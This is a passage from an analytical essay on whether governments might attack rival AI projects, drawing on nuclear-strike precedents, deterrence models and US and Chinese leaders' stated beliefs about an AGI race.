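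In June, after three months of war, the IAEA's overall assessment of Iran's nuclear programme had hardly changed. That is weak evidence about the damage, because the inspectors couldn't see the bombed sites. Without those inspections, the attackers had also lost their most reliable way of finding out what remained. By September there was alarm about another site, Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

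The attacks haven't settled the political dispute either. In July, American intelligence analysts concluded that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reports. In early December, talks were stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

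The raids on Iraq and Syria were over within hours. The campaign in Iran left the uranium and the expertise in place, and within nine months it led to a much larger war with the same aim. If a strike on an AI project left the researchers, methods and copies of the models intact, it could create similar pressure to strike again.

### What predicts an attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. A count of attacks alone would miss the many serious plans that were never carried out. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a strike on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear facilities, and William Perry, then defence secretary,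 later said the country had been prepared to risk a war. A diplomatic deal ended that crisis.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a government was more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or plan to, if the two had fought before, if the other country was highly authoritarian, and if their foreign-policy interests were very different. The estimated effect of past fighting is 2.845 (standard error 1.006), with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so past fighting almost certainly matters, but how much is unclear. Other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate.

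Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attacks. This seems to conflict with the archives, where both appear repeatedly as reasons for holding back. One possible explanation is that a severe threat first makes a government consider an attack, and the likely retaliation and condemnation matter later, when it decides whether to go ahead. A statistical comparison of all countries could easily detect the first effect and miss the second.

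The United States and China fought in Korea, and their interests often conflict. But only China is authoritarian, and Fuhrmann notes that every non-nuclear country whose nuclear programme was attacked was undemocratic. On this evidence, an American attack on a Chinese programme is more likely than a Chinese attack on an American one. RAND similarly suggests that a country protecting an AGI monopoly is more likely to attack than one that is behind.

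However, the targets in this dataset had no nuclear weapons. The finding that the threat of retaliation doesn't deter attacks therefore covers only conventional retaliation and can't be applied to China or the United States, which both have nuclear weapons.

### Targets that could retaliate with nuclear weapons

None of the programmes that Israel and the United States attacked belonged to a state with nuclear weapons.

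| Attacker and target | Target's nuclear weapons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union, 1945–49 | None until August 1949 | No attack |
| United States, China, 1961–64 | None until October 1964 | No attack |
| Soviet Union, China, 1969 | Small arsenal | Threats, then talks |
| Israel, Iraq, 1981 | None | Reactor destroyed |
| United States, North Korea, 1994 | None confirmed | Deal |
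| Israel, Syria, 2007 | None | Reactor destroyed |
| Israel and United States, Iran, 2025 and 2026 | None | Plants badly damaged, then war |

Iraq came closest to being an exception when it fired missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear complex during the 1991 Gulf War. Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. But the missiles missed by a long way, and Iraq wasn't trying to stop Israel from getting the bomb.

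This pattern suggests that nuclear weapons protect a programme, but they can't be the whole explanation. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before it got nuclear weapons in 1949, or China before it got them in 1964. Both countries were too large for an air raid to defeat. The countries that were attacked were much weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear-armed ally willing to fight for them.

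China and the United States are now both large, nuclear-armed countries, so the Soviet decision in 1969 is a better guide to a US–China crisis over AI than the raid on Osirak. It is only one case, though, and China's arsenal was then so small that Soviet leaders could still consider attacking it.

### How far AI resembles a nuclear programme

An AI project is harder to separate from the rest of the economy than a nuclear programme is. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology is used in only a small part of the economy and has facilities that outsiders can observe. Civilian and military AI are often the same technology.

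Civilian use doesn't reliably protect a facility. Osirak was bombed even though it was officially a civilian reactor under international inspection, and Iraq bombed an Iranian nuclear power plant several times in the 1980s. Data centres were attacked in the Iran war. But a large data centre may serve banks, hospitals and foreign companies, so destroying it would do wider harm than destroying a reactor that hasn't been switched on, and would look more like an attack on the whole country.

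Most leading AI projects are also private, and companies have an obvious commercial reason to build data centres. Rivals should therefore fear a data centre less than a secret government plant that enriches uranium to 60 percent, which has few innocent explanations.

A country can't make a uranium bomb without enriched uranium, so losing its only enrichment plant can stop its programme. AI chips are spread over many sites, and a country that loses half of them can still train models, only more slowly. An attack on AI chips is therefore less likely to fail completely than an attack on a nuclear programme, because destroying only some of the chips still benefits the attacker, but it is also less likely to stop the country's AI development.

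Lasting success would be even harder to achieve in an attack on an AI programme, because trained models can be copied. Inspectors have lost track of Iran's uranium even though Iran could only move it, not duplicate it. A company can store a trained model's files in several places, so bombing the data centre that produced it might destroy no knowledge. The chips are harder to replace, especially for China, which is already short of them. An attack would therefore most delay a country that still needed much more computing to reach its goal.

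AI also has no equivalent of the first nuclear test. When China tested its first bomb, eleven of the thirteen American stations able to detect the electromagnetic pulse did so. American leaders knew that China had the bomb, and they soon settled for deterring its use. In one of the collection's essays, Sarah Kreps, who also worked on the study of nuclear attacks, thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI arrives when states are unsure how close their rivals are to it. In another, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders will act on what they believe about a rival's AI, even if they are wrong.

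Without a clear threshold, a government has no obvious deadline for attacking, so it is easier to wait. But it also never gets a clear sign that prevention has failed, like the one the United States got when China first tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964, so it could go on considering an attack for years.

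## Whether an AI lead could be decisive, and whether leaders believe it

Nobody knows what superintelligence would enable an army to do, whereas a government that considered bombing a rival's nuclear programme had a fair idea of what the finished weapon would do. Against a country with nuclear weapons, a lead in AI would be decisive only if the leading country could prevent retaliation, or could force its rival to give way even though the rival could retaliate.

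### The case that it could

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that an AI lead could be decisive in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. The essay compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 of its tanks and lost only 31 in a 100-hour ground war. The war killed 292 people on the coalition side and 20,000 to 50,000 on Iraq's.

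If AI produced a century of progress in a decade, or ten years of progress every year, a country would need a lead of roughly two or three years to match the coalition's advantage. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, which would be worth about six years of progress at that rate. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of even a few months could be enough if one country had roughly human-level AI and the other had AI far above that level.

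Many AI researchers also expect progress to speed up that much. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of those in the 2023 expert survey thought technological progress was at least as likely as not to become ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They add that an early stage of this acceleration may already be visible in 2026, since AI coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering.

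Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, so Aschenbrenner also argues that an AI lead would defeat a country that has them. In his account, better sensors and analysis would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would cross the border undetected and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang distinguish two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" is the power to subdue rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove rivals' ability to retaliate. They think superintelligence could produce either, because it would speed up every later military invention.

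Faster economic growth could also give the leading country an advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks growth in the tens of percent a year is plausible once robots do physical work. If one country's economy grew by 30 percent a year and the other's by 3 percent, the ratio of the first to the second would increase about tenfold in a decade. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on how many AI chips it has, since each chip can run AI workers. The United States has far more AI chips than China.

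### Submarines and mobile launchers

James Fearon's bargaining model explains why a coming shift in power can lead to war. In an essay for the 2025 collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that AGI could cancel the effects of nuclear weapons only by making a disarming first strike possible or by providing an almost perfect defence. He considers both unlikely.

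Submarines are the hardest target. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, gave three reasons: the search area is tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might find them by combining sonar, magnetic readings and satellite images of their wakes, each too faint to use alone. But a navy could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon passes on a suggestion to put missile submarines in inland lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy could hunt them.

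Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. The United States already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training an AI to recognise them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search and bomb. But the countermeasures are cheap and don't require AI as good as the attacker's. China could hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, and move the real ones at night or under cloud.

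Random choices also help the defender. If a commander decides by flipping a coin in private, no AI can predict the decision before the order goes out. Fearon's example is a general choosing where to attack, but the same method should work for deciding where to send a missile launcher.

An attacker would also have to get thousands of steps right on the first attempt, with no realistic test beforehand, as Fearon points out. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, all of them would work only 37 percent of the time. To reach 90 percent, each step would need to be about 99.99 percent reliable. Real plans have backups, so this exaggerates the difficulty, but an AI's estimate of its own chances would still rest on simulations that nobody could check.

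### Command systems and missile defence

An attacker could also try to stop anyone from ordering the use of nuclear weapons, rather than destroy the weapons themselves. To prevent this, Fearon proposes cutting command systems off from outside networks much more strictly than now, and using printed tables of random codes for orders that have to travel by radio. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the world's five biggest problems if such an AI existed.

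Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider hacking the least certain part of the question. The American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground. An AI attack might still get through, and even a short disruption could give the attacker time to hunt for launchers. But the attacker couldn't test the malware on the real network without risking discovery. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system meant to launch a counterattack automatically.

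Missile defence has worse problems, because a defender has less than half an hour to track objects moving at twenty times the speed of sound and tell the warheads from the decoys. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Fearon adds that some newer missiles can change course unpredictably, and that crews can load the target before launch, so the defender has no signal to hijack.

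Warheads also don't have to arrive by missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. A country facing a perfect missile shield could hide small nuclear devices inside its rival's territory, and Fearon notes that smugglers get large amounts of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them. This might well preserve deterrence, but if American police found a Chinese nuclear device in a warehouse, the discovery could start a war.

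Fearon thinks economic growth gives a country little leverage over a nuclear power. By Winter-Levy's figures, the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they can't make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the poorer country can win if it cares more about the outcome.

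He accepts that AGI could help a country take territory that its rival values less than survival. This is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance. They disagree mainly about the strategic monopoly.

### How sure an attacker would need to be

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how demanding a first strike is. Let π be the chance that the strike succeeds, V the value of success, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the attack itself. The attacker breaks even when

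πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0

Ignoring I, the strike makes sense only if π is greater than D/(V + D). If retaliation would do ten times as much harm as success is worth, the attacker needs to be at least 91 percent sure. If it would do a hundred times as much, the attacker needs to be about 99 percent sure.

The paper then assumes that the loser of an AGI race has no such protection, because the winner would dominate completely and could not be punished. Fearon disputes that assumption, so the model can't help settle whether an AI lead could be decisive.

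Fearon treats first strikes and missile defence separately, but an attacker could combine them. Suppose each of China's roughly 600 warheads has the same chance of surviving the strike and then of getting past the interceptors, independent of the other warheads.

| Warheads destroyed in the strike | Survivors intercepted | Average number that land | Chance that none lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 30 | Almost 0 |
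| 95% | 90% | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 94% |

Combining the two systems makes a large difference, so two very good but imperfect systems could do together what neither could do alone. But the independence assumption overstates the attacker's chances, because warheads travel in groups and one overlooked submarine would release all of its missiles at once. Even the last row falls short of the 99 percent chance of success an attacker would need if a failed strike meant damage a hundred times greater than the gain from a successful one.

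Some strategists would object to the last column. Winter-Levy describes a long-running argument between those who think any surviving force deters and those who see a real difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. American policy has long followed the second view. A president who held it might take more risks in a crisis if AI cut the number of warheads expected to get through from thirty to three, though it is hard to picture one choosing to accept three in peacetime.

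### Whether defences could keep up

Most of Fearon's countermeasures take time. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). If AI produced new ways to find submarines every year, a navy that took 11 years to build one would always be behind.

But the attacker also needs years to build interceptors and satellites, retrain crews and persuade generals to trust a new system. Fearon expects such delays between any AI invention and its military use. If Chinese AI stays about seven months behind, China would have AI as good as what the United States started with long before the United States finished building anything large.

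The exception is an advance that needs hardly any new hardware. An AI that suddenly got much better at analyzing intelligence the United States already collects could locate launchers within weeks, and Beijing might not know. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say such temporary advantages could arise if AI improves faster than states adapt. The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s is a partial precedent. The Navy was good at it, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, but it never got close to being able to destroy them all. Of the claims for a decisive lead, this seems to me the most plausible over the next few years, especially against mobile launchers, although China could still respond with camouflage netting and decoys if it suspected anything.

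The strongest recent reply to Fearon is *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), which argues that deterrence has held because attack and defence on the necessary scale were far too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The country ahead in AI could then afford fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also use smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the moral barrier to launching one.

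Pimpale's essay gives the example of a $100,000 interceptor, which would require a hundredfold saving. A tenfold saving would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, production accounts for 31 to 51 percent of spending, and research and administration for the rest. If AI made all the research and administration free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require cutting production costs by 68 to 80 percent. Some of that is possible, since satellite parts that sell for over $100,000 can contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components, but it is a lot to expect within a decade. A rich enough country might still buy missile defence if interceptors cost the same as missiles, but its rival could then add decoys, which are cheaper than both.

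These projects would also be visible. A rival that saw the satellites going up would have years to build more weapons, negotiate, or attack the AI projects behind them. Pimpale thinks such an attack would be useful only if it came early.

AI may do more to help a country hide its nuclear weapons than to help an enemy find them. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes this case in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine", protecting nuclear weapons by filling an enemy's sensors with false signals. Geist also argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy doesn't go that far, but deterrence doesn't require such a strike to be impossible, since an attacker who is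 merely unsure of success has good reason to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, include the fog of war machine in their list of dangerous superweapons. It is probably both protective and dangerous, because deception that protects missiles could also hide preparations for an attack.

All these replies assume an AI that humans can more or less understand. Rendall and colleagues cite an argument that speculating about how superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power could be like gorillas wondering how humans would defeat them. They also criticise Fearon for treating superintelligence as too vague to plan for, since a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. This is a good reason not to put the chance of a decisive lead at zero, but it gives a leader little reason to strike first, because doing so would mean trusting a machine whose reasoning nobody could follow.

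### The argument that racing defeats itself

If an AI lead could be decisive, that might seem to be a reason for the United States to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it is a reason not to. They don't claim that superintelligence would be decisive. They take the assumptions of people who want a race and follow them to their conclusion:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage. This requires a very sudden leap in capability and a way round nuclear retaliation.
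2. States understand this, and they put their own survival first.
3. A nuclear-armed rival will therefore see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence.
4. The rival will consider a limited attack, by cyber or conventional means, less dangerous than letting the project succeed.

Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. The rival might not realise what is at stake, might not know how far the project has got, or might expect to win the race itself. They reject the first because the United States would then have no reason to race, and the second because a project of that size would be too hard to hide. The third requires a very close race, with no lead left over for safety work.

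Fearon attacks the first premise. Without it, countries have much less reason to race or to bomb a data centre. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes a similar dilemma. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race won't rule the world, and if AGI breaks deterrence, every country is in danger whoever wins.

The problem with the second premise is that belief comes in degrees. Racing costs money, while attacking the United States risks nuclear war, so a government needs much less confidence to justify racing than attacking. In the bargaining example, the declining state would not attack if the shift in power had only a 10 percent chance of happening, but a government could easily spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a 10 percent chance. If both governments put the odds at about 10 percent, they could race hard without either having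 a good reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman also dismiss their first exception too quickly. The United States could have reasons to build superintelligence even if China paid no attention. American companies want the profits, and officials may worry that China will take the technology seriously later. This exception matters because it resembles what many China specialists think is happening now.

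The third step doesn't follow automatically either, because a decisive advantage threatens a country's existence only if its owner would use it that way. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls such use "trampling" and accepts that rivals might risk nuclear war to avoid it. A rival would have less to fear if Washington could show convincingly that it wouldn't trample anyone, but Washington would again face the commitment problem.

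The last step holds only if an attack would work. Johnson estimated in his 1964 study that an attack on China's bomb programme would delay it by only four or five years, and copies of an AI model are easier to save than a reactor. The first premise makes an attack harder still, because if the decisive leap took only weeks, China would have to attack before it happened, based on a prediction. Stealing the technology, as the Soviet Union did during the original Manhattan Project, would probably be more attractive. Katzke and Futerman recognise this, and conclude that an American project faces either theft, which erases the lead, or an attack.

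Their argument does succeed against someone like Aschenbrenner, who is confident that superintelligence would be decisive and wants the United States to build it first by a wide margin. Anyone that confident should expect China to become confident too, and to act on that belief.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma. In their example, the outcome is worth 10 to each country if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the outcome is worth 2 to that country and 0 to the other. If the chance that the rival holds back is q, then holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better whenever q is above one in nine, so a country would need very little trust in its rival to prefer it.

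That result depends almost entirely on setting the value of winning alone at 2. If it were 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they think the winner would face war, loss of control over its AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Aschenbrenner thinks the winner would gain more, so he expects a treaty to break down because each side would be too tempted to race ahead.

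### Why beliefs matter more than the facts

Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst whose essay appears in the same collection as Fearon's, argues that leaders' expectations of AGI matter more for stability than how fast it arrives or what it can do. Beijing's belief that Washington was about to carry out a successful disarming strike could cause a war even if such a strike were technically impossible.

AGI could also turn out to be decisive even though China's leaders didn't believe it would be. Their disbelief would lower the risk of a preventive war, because they would see no reason to attack. But China might then lose everything without a fight, or face an American government tempted to use its advantage.

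Mueller also doubts that Chinese leaders would see an American victory in the race as final. They might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the expensive research and then using the results more effectively. Bombing American laboratories would undermine that strategy, since China would want to copy what they produce. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

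### What American leaders seem to believe

American leaders talk about AI as a contest with a single winner. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues report that by September 2026, President Trump was declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. His administration has said it wants "global AI dominance".

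It is less clear what leaders think they would win. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) calls the idea of an escalating race to AGI powerful but misleading. Reaching AGI before China was reportedly a major motive for the Biden administration's chip export controls. The article found the Trump administration more sceptical about AGI and more concerned with getting the world to use American chips and software, though just as competitive in its language.

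A president who believes that whoever wins AI wins may not believe that AI will find every Chinese submarine. Trump's slogan could equally describe a contest over market share. But Chinese officials have to guess what "dominance" means, and a cautious official might assume the worst. For this reason, Winter-Levy and Lalwani advise American leaders to be careful when they talk about racing for a wonder weapon.

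### What Chinese leaders seem to believe

Most specialists think the Chinese government cares more about using AI than about reaching AGI. OODA Loop's *China Has a Different Vision for AI. It Might Be Smarter* (2025) noted that Xi Jinping had recently said little about AGI and wanted an industry "strongly oriented toward applications". AEI's *China's AI Strategy* describes officials who want AI used throughout the economy as soon as possible. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) contrasts China's several aims with an American obsession with AGI.

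Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing yet. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and companies linked to the United States created almost all of the narrative that China is racing. Some are technology companies, which benefit from that narrative when they ask for lighter regulation. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China might start to race if enough Americans act as though it already has.

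Xi's most important recent statement on the subject, a speech in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). Those technologies spread through whole economies over decades, unlike the atomic bomb, to which Aschenbrenner compares AI. Xi's list is not wholly reassuring, however, because the steam engine helped Britain defeat China in the nineteenth century, and Xi went on to warn against a "new historical injustice" in AI.

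Much of the speech was about who writes the rules for AI. In it, Xi announced WAICO, an international AI organisation with 29 founding members, all of them, including Russia, from what Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) calls the Global South. A leader who expected superintelligence to overturn world politics within a few years would have little reason to spend those years recruiting members for a standards body. But the organisation costs China almost nothing, and China could build it while also preparing for such an upheaval.

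Beijing appears to be taking advanced AI more seriously. In *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, Ma (2026) interprets Xi's presence at the World AI Conference as a sign that AI has gone from a technology priority to a central part of China's geopolitical strategy. Xi also asked how people should get along with "thinking machines". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of China specialists, one contributor thought Xi's wording could reflect growing worry that AI systems might behave unpredictably. The forum also discussed reports that China may restrict foreign access to its open models. It might do so for safety or to keep valuable technology at home.

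The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* goes further, arguing that the Chinese state now considers AGI both achievable and necessary and is pursuing it alongside wide adoption of AI. Part of its evidence is a statement by Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, that AGI is certain and superintelligence is the ultimate goal. Wu's statement shows what a Chinese technology company wants its investors to hear. It is weaker evidence of what Xi believes, although the government could stop a company from saying such things and hasn't.

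Public statements can't show what Chinese leaders privately believe, because a government that feared an American superintelligence would be unwise to announce it. Data centre construction doesn't show it either, since China needs data centres for adoption and could also use them in a race to AGI. On the evidence so far, Beijing seems to see AI as a very important industry in which it can tolerate being a few months behind. That makes a Chinese attack on American AI projects unlikely for now, but the belief could change much faster than the technology. AEI describes a panel on China's AI strategy at which one participant, Krejsa, asked whether Xi would find even a thin American lead "nearly intolerable" if he listened to what American laboratories say AI will do to the economy. The panel largely left the question unanswered.

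## How visibility and secrecy affect misperception

If leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, it matters how much of that AI they can see.

### What each side can see

Large data centres are hard to hide, because they need a lot of land, power and cooling, and satellites can photograph them. In the essays collected by Kreps and colleagues, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage adds that a few companies dominate the supply of advanced AI chips. Nvidia and other American firms work with chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, which depend on machines from the Netherlands. Governments can therefore estimate fairly well how much computing power a rival has. They can also test any model a company releases. Many leading Chinese models are easy to examine because anyone can download them. If China does restrict foreign access to its open models, Washington will lose some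 of its best evidence about Chinese AI.

But outsiders can know where chips are without knowing who controls them. Brundage notes that a country can run a data centre on foreign soil, and Chinese companies have reportedly flown suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around American chip controls. Outsiders also can't easily tell what a data centre is computing, and better algorithms let a country get more from the same chips. The Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking beat Grok 3 with about one eightieth of the computation, which would have surprised anyone who compared only the two projects' data centres.

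Models that a company has finished but not released are also hard for a rival to see. Around 2023, companies sometimes held a new model back for many months, while by 2025 they typically gave outside testers only days or weeks before release. A shorter wait makes the public models a better guide to what a company has in private. Military uses are harder to see, because an army and a bank can run the same model. Intentions are the hardest to see, as Britain found when it tried to judge the purpose of the German fleet before 1914.

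Spying fills some of these gaps. RAND researchers found that the leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out skilled government hackers. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and a year later American prosecutors charged a Chinese national with stealing AI secrets from Google. China may therefore know more about American projects than an outside observer would guess.

### Why hidden build-ups are more dangerous

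Fearon's model of preventive war takes the shift in power as given. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large and fast shifts result from a government's decision to arm, which a rival can threaten to punish. In the paper's model, peace always holds if the rival can see a build-up perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters the build-up. War becomes possible when a state might arm in secret and present its rival with a finished weapon, because the rival, knowing this, may attack without firm evidence of a build-up.

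A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs a state 3, is worth 10 if it succeeds, and brings an attack costing the state 10 if the rival detects it. If the chance of detection is s, the programme is worth

10(1 − s) − 10s − 3 = 7 − 20s

This is positive only if s is below 35 percent. If detection is better than that, the state doesn't arm, so the rival has no reason to attack.

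If detection is worse, the state may arm, and a rival that sees no weapons programme can't be sure there isn't one. Suppose the finished weapon would do the rival 10 units of harm and a war to prevent it would do 2. The rival gains from attacking whenever it thinks the chance of a hidden programme is above 20 percent. If it attacks right at that threshold and its estimate is accurate, four out of five attacks will hit a state that isn't arming. A preventive war is more likely to be a mistake when it would do the attacker less harm, because the attacker will act on weaker suspicion. If the war would do only 1 unit of harm, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and nine out of ten attacks at that threshold will be mistakes.

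A war between the United States and China wouldn't be easy. If the attacker would lose 100 in a war to prevent a loss of 10, the war wouldn't be justified even if the smaller loss were otherwise certain. The argument applies better to a small strike or act of sabotage that a government believes it can keep from escalating.

The model's reassuring half also fits AI less well than it fits nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro contrast military investment with economic growth, and AI is partly both. American companies build data centres to make money, and Washington is unlikely to shut them down in response to a threat from Beijing. If a threat can't stop the shift in power, Fearon's original result applies, and war is possible even when both sides have complete information.

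*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme over time through imperfect intelligence and holds off attacking until the bomb seems close. The programme's advances and the other state's discovery of them both happen at random times. The result can be that the rival unexpectedly acquires a bomb, a crisis over a suspected bomb, or a "mistaken" war against a programme that was further behind than it looked.

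The record of real nuclear programmes gives this some support. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises the test, which covered 219 cases. In peacetime, the chance of an attack was about 6 percent when intelligence estimated that the bomb was less than four years away, and 1.9 percent when the estimate was longer. Governments were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the bomb seemed near. The attack rates reflect at most about thirteen attacks, so the threefold difference between them is uncertain, but the larger difference in serious consideration is in the same direction.

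Better monitoring can make war less likely but proliferation more likely. A government that can see that a programme is far from success will relax, which gives the programme a chance to advance before anyone reacts. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) presents an early version of the model, joint work with Bas, in which states have another reason to press ahead, because they can get a better deal for giving up an advanced programme than an early one. China might speed up its AI development partly to strengthen its position in talks, and to Washington that would look much the same as an attempt to win.

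### How much a warning sign is worth

Suppose American analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that China is close to a breakthrough that would change the balance of power. Then a leading Chinese laboratory abruptly stops publishing its research. Suppose a laboratory would stop publishing in 80 percent of cases where a breakthrough was near and 20 percent of cases where it wasn't, because companies also go quiet for commercial reasons.

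Out of 1,000 such situations, a breakthrough would be near in 100, and the sign would appear in 80 of those. It would also appear in 180 of the other 900. A breakthrough would therefore be near in 80 of the 260 situations where the sign appeared, or 31 percent. Seeing the sign should roughly triple the analysts' estimate of the chance that a breakthrough is near, but more than two thirds of such alarms would be false.

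The false-alarm rate makes most of the difference:

| Chance of the sign when no breakthrough is near | Chance of a breakthrough, given the sign |
|---|---|
| 20% | 31% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 90% |

A second, equally strong sign would also raise the probability from 31 percent to 64 percent, but only if it were independent of the first. If two agencies rely on the same informant, their reports count as one sign.

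Secrecy also makes the absence of a sign less informative. In the original example, if the laboratory keeps publishing, the chance of a breakthrough falls from 10 percent to under 3. If China hid its progress so well that only 30 percent of real breakthroughs gave any sign, the chance would fall only to about 9 percent. A country that had made no breakthrough would then have trouble proving that it hadn't.

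How a government responds to a 31 percent chance depends on how much it would lose from war, though some leaders treat a small chance as a certainty. A government willing to attack at 20 percent would attack, and would usually be wrong. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that most models of preventive war predict too many wars because they assume that states know a shift in power is coming. If states have to estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, they fight less often, though commitment problems can still lead to war.

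### Korea, the missile gap and Iraq

China's secrecy contributed to the only war it has fought with the United States. In early October 1950, as American forces prepared to enter North Korea, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would intervene. Washington largely dismissed this as a bluff. Chinese troops began crossing into Korea on October 19, moving at night and hiding by day. When General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive meant to end the war on November 24, his headquarters believed that at most about 70,000 Chinese soldiers were in the country. There were about 300,000, and within weeks they had driven his forces out of the North.

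Hiding the army protected it from bombing and gave China a great military success, but it also hid the best evidence that Zhou meant what he said. MacArthur might have stopped well short of the Chinese border if he had known how large a force was waiting for him, though Mao may already have decided to fight. The Americans knew that China had a large army just across the border in Manchuria, but they misjudged whether China would use it, and then how much of it had already crossed.

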